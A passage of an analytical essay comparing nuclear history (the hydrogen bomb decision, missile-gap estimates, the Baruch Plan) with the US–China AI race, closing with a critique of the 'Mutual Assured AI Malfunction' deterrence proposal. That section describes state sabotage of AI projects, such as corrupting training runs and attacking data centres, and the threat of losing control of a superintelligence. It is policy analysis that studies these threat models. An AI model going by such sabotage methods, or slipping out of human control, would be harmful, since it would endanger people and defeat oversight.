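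Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed using the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the fuel, whereas earlier designs had aimed mainly to heat it. Nuclei in dense fuel collide more often, so the fuel burns more quickly and can produce heat faster than it loses it. The United States tested a device based on this idea on 1 November 1952. In March 1954 it tested a bomb that a plane could carry and that was over a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

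Participants later disagreed about whether the idea could have come sooner. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, called it an unpredictable inspiration that more money or staff would not have produced. Teller called it a natural result of earlier work, which implied that a bigger programme would have found it years earlier. Galison and Bernstein note that Teller's opponents were praising his genius while he played it down. Each man's account suited his view of whether Los Alamos had been too slow.

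### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer supported the new design when he saw it in 1951. Three years later he explained that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked.

People often take this as a confession that technical excitement overrode moral doubt. That may be partly true, since the moral argument of 1949 didn't depend on the design being poor. But there was also a more respectable reason to change sides, which was that if the Americans had found a workable method, the Soviets could find one too. Bethe had always said that he might work on the bomb if the Soviets seemed likely to get it, and he joined the effort. Fermi and Rabi could give the same reason, because their pledge depended on Soviet restraint. It fits Oppenheimer's position less well, because he had sided with the majority, who opposed the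 Super even if the Soviets built one. By 1951 Truman had also settled the policy, and the United States was at war in Korea.

Oppenheimer made the remark at a hearing on whether he was a security risk. In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, had accused him of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Strauss, who by then chaired the AEC, had earlier complained that men who first cited moral reasons against the Super were now citing scientific ones. The scientific objections of 1950 were correct, because the original design didn't work, though it was reasonable to be suspicious of the change in argument.

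All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Teller testified that if Oppenheimer had given the project moral support in 1945, the country could have had the bomb about four years earlier. He added that he would prefer to see its vital interests in "hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". Six other supporters of the bomb defended Oppenheimer, five of them in person. The hearing board found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The AEC withdrew his clearance in June 1954, giving his character and associations as its reasons. (The US government voided that decision in 2022.)

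### Did events refute the 1949 advice?

The hydrogen bomb's success is sometimes taken as proof that the advisers were wrong. But they had given it better than even odds within five years, and the first test came in three. Strauss's two years was too short. The committee had also refused to give odds for any particular design, which was wise, since the one they were discussing failed. (A single success can't show whether the right figure was 55% or 90%.)

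A later forecast failed badly. Around the end of 1950, another panel under Oppenheimer judged that the hydrogen bomb was unlikely within five years, but Teller and Ulam came up with the idea for a workable design within months. The panel had good reasons to doubt the existing design but extended that doubt to every other design.

The strategic advice is harder to judge. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, argues that it was basically correct. Herbert York was the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, so he was not a natural critic of the bomb. Two weeks after the 1952 test, the United States exploded an ordinary atomic bomb about 40 times as powerful as the Hiroshima one, which supports the claim that it could have retaliated without a Super. The Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 but no true hydrogen bomb until November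 1955, 20 months after the American test of March 1954. York thinks the United States could have waited safely and might have prevented the race.

However, the United States gained its 20-month lead without waiting, so the lead would have been smaller if it had waited. The majority's hope of leading by example also looks weak. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Fermi and Rabi's proposal holds up better because it relied on detecting tests and would have let the United States go ahead if the Soviets refused to join.

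So the advice was right about the odds, but its judgment of Soviet behaviour was doubtful. It mostly addressed whether the United States should want such a weapon at all, which a successful test couldn't settle.

### Whom secrecy kept out

In November 1949, after the Washington Post revealed the debate, Truman barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the hydrogen bomb in public. He extended the order in January. Several advisers came to believe that open discussion could have changed the outcome. Hatz cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who similarly argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

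The security case for silence was weak. The commissioners had agreed that general discussion would reveal no secrets, and Strauss himself wrote that the Soviets certainly knew the principle. Fuchs had even attended the 1946 Los Alamos conference on the Super. Bethe made the better argument, that a public controversy might push the Soviets into a race. People's views on secrecy didn't follow from their views on the bomb, since McMahon wanted to build it but urged Truman to explain it to the United Nations, while Szilard opposed it but didn't think the public was ready to judge.

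A poll taken around the announcement found 73% of respondents in favour of developing the bomb and 18% against. But about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first, and by March that had risen to 68%, even though most people expected talks to fail. An open debate might therefore have gained support for something like Fermi and Rabi's proposal. It probably wouldn't have stopped the bomb, since Galison and Bernstein consider Truman's decision virtually inevitable given his own inclinations, the pressure from Congress and his trust in Acheson.

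Secrecy did more obvious harm to the technical work. In March 1950 Bradbury was struggling to recruit theorists, and he asked Washington to tell scientists "the real state of affairs", which was that the project needed new physics more than it needed engineers. He thought Stalin would learn very little from the disclosure.

Openness wouldn't have solved everything, because some people with clearance also kept quiet. Robert Serber, a leading theorist at Berkeley, spoke to the advisers in October 1949 about a proposed reactor. He was already convinced that the Super as then conceived would never work, and he was relieved not to have to discuss it.

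## Estimating a rival's strength, from the missile gap to the AI race

In the hydrogen bomb debate, both sides had to guess what Soviet scientists were doing. US intelligence agencies made many such guesses during the Cold War, and the government has declassified enough of them to compare with what the Soviet Union actually had. Some were far too high and others far too low.

### Why estimates tend to run high

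Underestimating an enemy's missiles may leave a country open to attack, while overestimating them wastes money. Suppose that each missile an analyst misses does nine times as much harm as each one wrongly added. The estimate with the lowest expected harm is then the number that has a 90% chance of being high enough, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the analyst knows only that the enemy has between 0 and 200 missiles, with every number equally likely, that estimate is 180, although the middle of the range is 100. If better evidence narrows the range to between 0 and 20, the cautious estimate falls to 18 and the middle to 10.

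Caution therefore inflates an estimate most when there is least evidence. This is harmless if everyone knows that the 180 includes a safety margin, but a planner who takes it as the most likely number and adds another margin counts the same caution twice.

Estimates can also serve the interests of the people who make or quote them, even if no one lies. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, Bird and Bird explain that government rules in the 1950s left intelligence on Soviet forces mainly to the American armed services, whose budgets depended partly on the threat. When agencies disagree, politicians can quote whichever figure suits them, which for an opposition candidate is usually the highest.

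### The bomb that came early

The first important estimate of Soviet strength in the Cold War was too low. At the end of the Second World War, Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and Truman thought they never would, according to the website War on the Rocks.

The CIA's analysts did better, at least at first. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated the mid-1953 estimate in September, three days before Truman announced the test.

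The analysts' main mistake was about uranium. The Soviet Union had no known high-grade ore, and the analysts assumed Western export controls were keeping equipment out. In January 1947, a source in an East German chemical plant reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviets, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was producing uranium metal, and it was enough to make perhaps 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts discounted the report because prewar geological surveys showed too little ore for such a large programme. But the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts didn't know about.

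The analysts also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project, but Steury points out that the Soviets had help from spies and German scientists and knew that a bomb could work.

Fay (2014) disputes that this was a failed prediction, arguing that intelligence estimates are not meant to predict. That is a fair defence of the 1946 estimate, whose range began only four months after the test. It is less convincing for the later estimates, because anyone planning around a "most probable" date of mid-1953 would have been wrong by nearly four years.

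### The missile gap

The next errors were overestimates. At an air display in 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stand in different formations. American observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred that the Soviets might have 40, as the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts. Those ten were probably the only Bisons in existence. Fears of a "bomber gap" lasted until about 1958.

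By then the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, both in 1957. That December the agencies estimated that it would probably have its first ten ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 100 a year after that and 500 after two or three years (CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957)). Later National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' agreed written judgements, lowered the numbers, slowly at first and then very quickly:

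| Estimate issued | ICBMs ready to launch by mid-1961 | By mid-1963 | Air Force's own figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Over 100, perhaps 500 | Not estimated | None |
| 1958 | Over 100, perhaps 500 | Not estimated | None |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 400 (CIA) | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (current force) | 75–125 | 250 |
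| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 | |

CIA's 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, explains in a footnote that the figures of 100 and 500 were "selected arbitrarily" to give some measure of what Soviet industry could produce. They were not forecasts, but people compared them with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann calls this comparing apples and oranges.

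In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviets would probably do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. The change was sensible, but the new "probable" figure for Soviet missiles in mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high.

The analysts' biggest error was to assume that the Soviets would build large numbers of their first ICBM. The missile performed well in tests, but it was very large, needed a lot of equipment to launch and couldn't hold its supercooled fuel for long. In September 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile (CIA, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

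Some clues had suggested that the force was small. Roland Inlow, who studied Soviet missiles at the CIA, calculated that a force of 500 might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any sign of them. The Air Force answered that the agencies were missing the evidence. This was hard to refute, since American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

Satellites settled the argument over the missile gap. The first successful mission of the Corona programme, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 spy-plane flights over the Soviet Union. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. If launchers were grouped in complexes of eight, scattered at random, and the agencies could see half of the likely areas, the chance of missing an entire force of 160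 launchers would be about one in a million, but the chance of missing a force of 16 would be one in four. Partial coverage could therefore rule out a huge force but could not distinguish 4 launchers from 20. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that the gap was a hoax.

### Who wanted which number

The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, and the services' figures matched their interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, expected the Soviets to have 200 ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected 50 (*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961)). But even the lowest figure was more than ten times too high, and the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, expected three times the lowest figure. Budgets therefore explain the order of the estimates better than why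 they were all too high. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, came closer on ICBMs but did poorly on shorter-range missiles, which suggests that assumptions mattered a great deal.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, knew how weak the evidence was. In a February 1961 note, reproduced in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), he wrote that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was so serious that they felt they "do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers".

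Politicians on both sides found the high figures useful. John F. Kennedy said on television in October 1960 that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons". The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production and told his son that what mattered was "that Americans believed in our power". But the first American ICBM had been ready in September 1959, and the United States never had fewer deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap, according to the Arms Control Association.

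Some of the Soviet missile threat was real. The September 1961 estimate that sharply cut the ICBM figure also confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

### Too low again, and then Team B

During the 1960s the agencies underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had previously overestimated it, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. The error was much smaller as a share of the force, because the Soviets had far more missiles by then. The analysts had not realised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States.

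This record gave critics a good argument. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wanted independent experts to review the same evidence as the government's analysts. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The best-known of the outside groups, Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. Its report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), argued that the agencies had concentrated on weapons and paid too little attention to the aims of Soviet leaders, who in its view wanted superiority.

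Some of Team B's forecasts were much too high. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. The Space Review describes how American agencies argued for years about how much fuel the Backfire carried, because its range decided whether an arms treaty should count it. Team B also noted that nobody had found a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The Air Force had treated missing evidence in much the same way in 1960.

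An internal CIA review of the Team B exercise, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, found that the record since 1960 supported much of Team B's criticism, but called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet policy, later concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*. They can both be partly right, since the agencies had underestimated Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s, but that doesn't mean all their estimates in 1976 were too low.

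*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, a Senate Intelligence Committee report, took no position on whose estimates were right. The committee thought an outside review was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid points, especially technical ones. Its main complaint was that the group on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. Critics who all expect a higher estimate are likely to find reasons for one, so a third team that expected a lower estimate would have made the experiment much more informative.

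### Putting numbers on words

Kent had spent years on a different problem, which was that readers couldn't tell how confident the analysts were. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent had been thinking of about 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

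Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, proposed a fixed scale:

- "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points
- "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12
- "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10
- "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10
- "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5

He wanted analysts to save "possible" for cases in which they couldn't give odds.

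In its introduction to Kent's essay, the CIA concedes that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail" at the time. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, looked for 50 expressions in estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. By far the most common, with over 700 uses, was "will", which sounds more certain than anything on Kent's scale. US intelligence agencies eventually adopted his idea. Since 2015, a directive for all of them has tied expressions of probability to percentages, although "probable" now means 55% to 80%, a little lower than Kent wanted.

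A scale like this would have done little to prevent the missile gap. The damaging claim in 1957 was that the Soviets "could" have 500 ICBMs within a few years. Even if analysts had put the odds of that at 75%, readers still wouldn't have known whether the Soviets intended to build them.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Claims about China and AI are often ambiguous in the same way. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, which it defined as AI that equals or beats people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (MeriTalk). The commission wrote that the two countries were "neck and neck", with different leaders in different technologies (quoted in The Decoder, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style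 AGI program to outpace China*).

Critics objected that the commission had offered very little evidence of a race for AGI. Parity across a range of technologies does not show that one is under way. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aimed to make use of AI, not to achieve AGI (Chan (2026)). The best reply is that goals can change faster than capabilities. Soviet leaders, for example, built only a handful of their first ICBMs but hundreds of later ones.

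### DeepSeek

In January 2025 many Americans raised their estimate of China's AI capabilities. On the 20th DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek had put the cost of training the model R1 was built on at about $5.6 million, and some investors concluded that advanced AI would no longer need so many chips.

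The $5.6 million covered only DeepSeek's final training run, as the company had said. Much of the commentary omitted that caveat and left out the cost of staff, earlier experiments and buying the chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. He was arguing for stricter export controls on chips, which would help his company. Even by his account, a Chinese company was less than a year behind.

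People drew opposite conclusions from the same DeepSeek model. Some thought export controls had failed, while others thought they needed tightening because chips were the main thing holding DeepSeek back. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because anyone can test a downloadable model but only its developer knows for certain which chips trained it. In 2026, Cunningham was still trying to work out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* how far Chinese companies could train leading models on domestic hardware. One claim was that the delivery company Meituan had trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips.

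### How large is the gap?

The size of China's gap with the United States depends heavily on what people measure.

| Comparison | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in known AI clusters, March 2025 | China has about 13% as much as the US | At least 80% of the world's clusters |
| A leading Chinese site and the world's largest site, November 2026 | About 7% | Every other site |
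| New AI computing power from Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 | Huawei makes about 0.5% as much | Imports, smuggled chips and other Chinese makers |
| Scores of the best models, 2026 | China is 2.7 percentage points behind | Cost, number of users and unreleased models |

The first and last rows come from figures collected by the website *US vs China*. The second comes from Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), which compares Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison is good evidence that China lacks a site as powerful as the largest American one, but weaker evidence about national totals, because a country can spread its chips over many sites.

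The third row follows from two other estimates by Epoch AI. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of roughly 200 to 1. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, for a total gap of roughly 100 to 1. The memory gap would therefore shrink to less than a sixth of its size, while the gap in total computing power would only about halve.

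Nvidia also sells chips worldwide, so its lead over Huawei doesn't measure America's lead over China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. That gain would depend more on US export policy than on Chinese engineering.

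Even an accurate count of a rival's chips can give a misleading estimate of its computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, by their peak speed. But developers may get less out of Chinese chips with the same peak speed because their software is buggier and less well documented than Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

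China can be far behind in chips but close in model scores because training one strong model takes only part of a country's computing power, and a follower can save effort by copying published methods or training on a leader's outputs. A chip shortage does more to limit how many experiments researchers can run and how many people can use the finished model. Scores also leave out the stronger models that the leading American companies have not released.

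The gap could be different again in military use. A drone that recognises targets may need only a small model, and an army that trains its officers well could get more from an older model than a rival gets from the best one. Policy can also limit what a government uses. When US agencies stopped using Anthropic's products in March 2026, American AI was as capable as before, but the government could use less of it. Outsiders can't see most military systems on either side, so confident claims about who leads in them are especially doubtful.

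In early 2026, some Chinese executives played down their chances of overtaking the United States, and were more cautious than many American commentators (eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026)). They had reason to, since a company that looks weak is a less obvious target for export controls. Khrushchev, by contrast, had an incentive to exaggerate Soviet strength, and an analyst who learned from the missile gap to assume that rivals always exaggerate could now underestimate Chinese companies.

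### Starting a race, or losing one

A claim that a rival is racing can help start the race. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. It soon had far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders then made great sacrifices to catch up. By the late 1960s they had built the large missile force that Americans had feared too early. The false estimates were only one cause, because Soviet leaders probably wanted several hundred ICBMs anyway. But if Congress funded a crash programme for AGI because it believed China had one, Chinese leaders who had preferred practical uses of AI would have a strong reason to start their own, which would make the original claim look correct.

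Ignoring a real rival has also done harm. American officials had expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years, so the Soviet test of 1949 came as a shock. It set off the rushed decision on the hydrogen bomb and contributed to the call in NSC 68 for a huge increase in military spending, as the National Security Archive notes. A more accurate estimate might have given the government time to think. Analysts in the late 1940s had put too much weight on the scarcity of uranium ore and on export controls they assumed were working. An official who dismisses Chinese AI because of the 7% figure would be reasoning in much the same way, with chips in place of ore. Both the calcium shipments and R1 were warnings against such reasoning.

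Better evidence is useful whether the worry is overestimating a rival or underestimating it. The Corona spy satellites were worth having whether the Soviets had 4 launchers or 400. Satellites can also find large data centres and help analysts estimate their power supply, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. Such a rule would help with chips and services that American companies sell, but much less with those that Huawei makes and uses in China.

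## What the nuclear comparison can and cannot show

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI, or for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), draw on nuclear history. Each relies on a feature of that history that AI may not share.

### What 43 works took from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly used nuclear history or theory. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, and those that made no recommendations. The 43 works cover four problem areas:

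- The early years of a powerful technology. Toby Ord, for example, infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.
- International security. One model of a technology race found that investing in safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
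- International institutions. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement.
- Safety rules within a country. These works look more at nuclear power than at weapons, and borrow ideas such as making operators show that a risk is below a set level.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not much alike. It supplies warnings about what has failed before, concepts such as deterrence, and precedents for bold proposals. In 1946, governments seriously discussed putting atomic energy under an international body, which makes a similar proposal for AI chips harder to dismiss as naive.

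Hatz counts a nuclear policy as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI, so almost any history could count as useful. A precedent for a bold proposal shows only that politicians can take such an idea seriously. Her selection rules also favour the analogy, because people who think nuclear history has little to teach are unlikely to write a detailed study of it.

### Which lessons the differences weaken

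A difference between AI and nuclear weapons matters only to lessons that depend on it.

| How AI differs | Nuclear lesson that this weakens |
|---|---|
| It is general-purpose, and the same model can repair software or attack it | Governments can restrict the dangerous uses without much cost to the rest of the economy |
| Private companies build it | Governments can stop or share a programme simply by agreeing to (in the 1940s they owned and paid for all of it) |
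| Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them | Controlling scarce materials is enough to stop the spread |
| More capability keeps being useful, with no obvious limit | Rivals will settle into a stable balance (a country that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack gains much less from more bombs) |
| People dispute what it can do | A shared danger will bring rivals to negotiate (after Hiroshima, nobody doubted that the bomb worked) |

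The third difference is less of a problem for proposals to control AI chips, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does nothing about a model that someone has already published.

Some differences make agreement easier on AI than it was on nuclear weapons. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, suggest that a balanced bargain would have been easier to find if power had been more equal. The United States and China are much more evenly matched in AI. Great powers today also know more about each other than the two sides did in 1946.

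### The Baruch Plan

Advocates of international control most often cite the attempt to put atomic energy under the United Nations as a precedent. The effort began in 1944, before the bomb existed, when Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly came away believing that Bohr might be a security risk.

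In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

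Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN, and Baruch made the consultants' version tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. His plan removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". It would start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little in the early stages. The United States could therefore learn what the Soviets had and then withdraw, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

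Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan.

There are several explanations for the failure:

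- The terms were unfair. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.
- Stalin would have rejected any terms. He had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.
- The Americans were not committed either. Many officials expected their monopoly to last for years and to give them leverage. One historian has even argued that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda, although a study for Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, describes it as "an early, serious attempt" at control.
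- No inspection scheme could have satisfied both sides. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved it. Boudreaux's advice to avoid proposals that lock in one country's lead is sensible, but if Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a fairer plan would probably have failed too.

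They also infer that a crisis can turn a radical proposal into official policy, though support for it may be shallow. Baruch, for example, backed international control only on terms that required the United States to give up very little. They warn that this is a single case, so they put more weight on how officials made decisions than on the plan's failure, which is very weak evidence about whether another plan would succeed.

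Officials can know that a technology works and still have to guess how much of it exists and whether anyone can control it. Everyone knew that the bomb worked, but in January 1946 American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants hoped that "denaturing" reactor fuel, by mixing in other isotopes, would make it very hard to use in a weapon. Other scientists soon called this impractical, and later experience proved them right.

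Ignorance of Soviet progress may also have helped prevent a war. In the late 1940s several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviets got the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no attack came, including a war-weary public and a stock of only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Another was that officials were overconfident about their lead. Better intelligence might have made an attack more likely.

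### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known recent proposal to apply nuclear deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other powers would therefore sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear superpower refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

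The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A state would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, missile strikes and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make this ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 so that both would stay vulnerable.

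The best argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in "Superintelligence Strategy" is that the alternatives are worse. The paper predicts that countries would break a voluntary pause if nobody could enforce it. It also argues that a national crash programme would frighten rivals into attacking, and that satellites could easily spot the programme's data centres. The paper claims that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to damage and AI companies are easy to spy on.

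Nuclear deterrence and MAIM need very different evidence. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. Under MAIM, it has to act before the feared system exists, based on an estimate of how close its rival is to building it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they call MAIM pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

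### Deterrence when neither side can see

A threat deters only if holding back makes an attack less likely. Suppose a government gains G if it races to superintelligence unhindered, and loses S if a rival sabotages the effort. If the government holds back, it gains nothing, but the rival may misread the signs and sabotage its ordinary data centres, in which case it still loses S. Let h be the chance of sabotage if the government races, and f the chance if it holds back.

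- Racing brings (1 − h) × G − h × S on average.
- Holding back brings −f × S.

Holding back is better only when G / S is less than (h − f) / (1 − h).

| Chance of sabotage if the government races | Chance if it holds back | The threat works if the prize is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 3.5 times the loss |
| 80% | 60% | 1 times the loss |
| 50% | 10% | 0.8 times the loss |
| 50% | 50% | Nothing, so it never works |

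False alarms therefore weaken deterrence just as missed projects do. The prize, which MAIM's supporters themselves describe as possible world domination, may also be very large compared with the loss. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a government that gives up its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. But leaders who expected to lose control of a superintelligence would see a much smaller prize, or none.

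If a government considering sabotage thinks that a rival's dominance would be 19 times as bad as a needless attack, it should act once the chance of a breakthrough exceeds 5%. But a needless attack on a nuclear power could start a war, which might raise the threshold far above 5%. Neither side can be sure what threshold the other is using. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worries about extinction from AI, similarly objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a project.

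It is less clear what to look for when monitoring AI than it was during the missile gap, when analysts knew they were looking for launchers. Jason Ross Arnold explains the difficulties in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Governments can watch chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. A rival that stockpiles chips may only be planning a national cloud service. The work is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Spying can raise tensions too, because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can also steal its methods. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, also expresses doubt that great powers would recognise the critical threshold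 in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but they also claim that MAIM would make the race safer, and that claim depends on what each side can see.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed. The red line they propose for AI is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. A company could reach it gradually, by handing over one task after another inside an ordinary data centre, and outsiders might see nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years between that point and superintelligence,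 which would leave a rival time to react, but only if it noticed that the line had been crossed.

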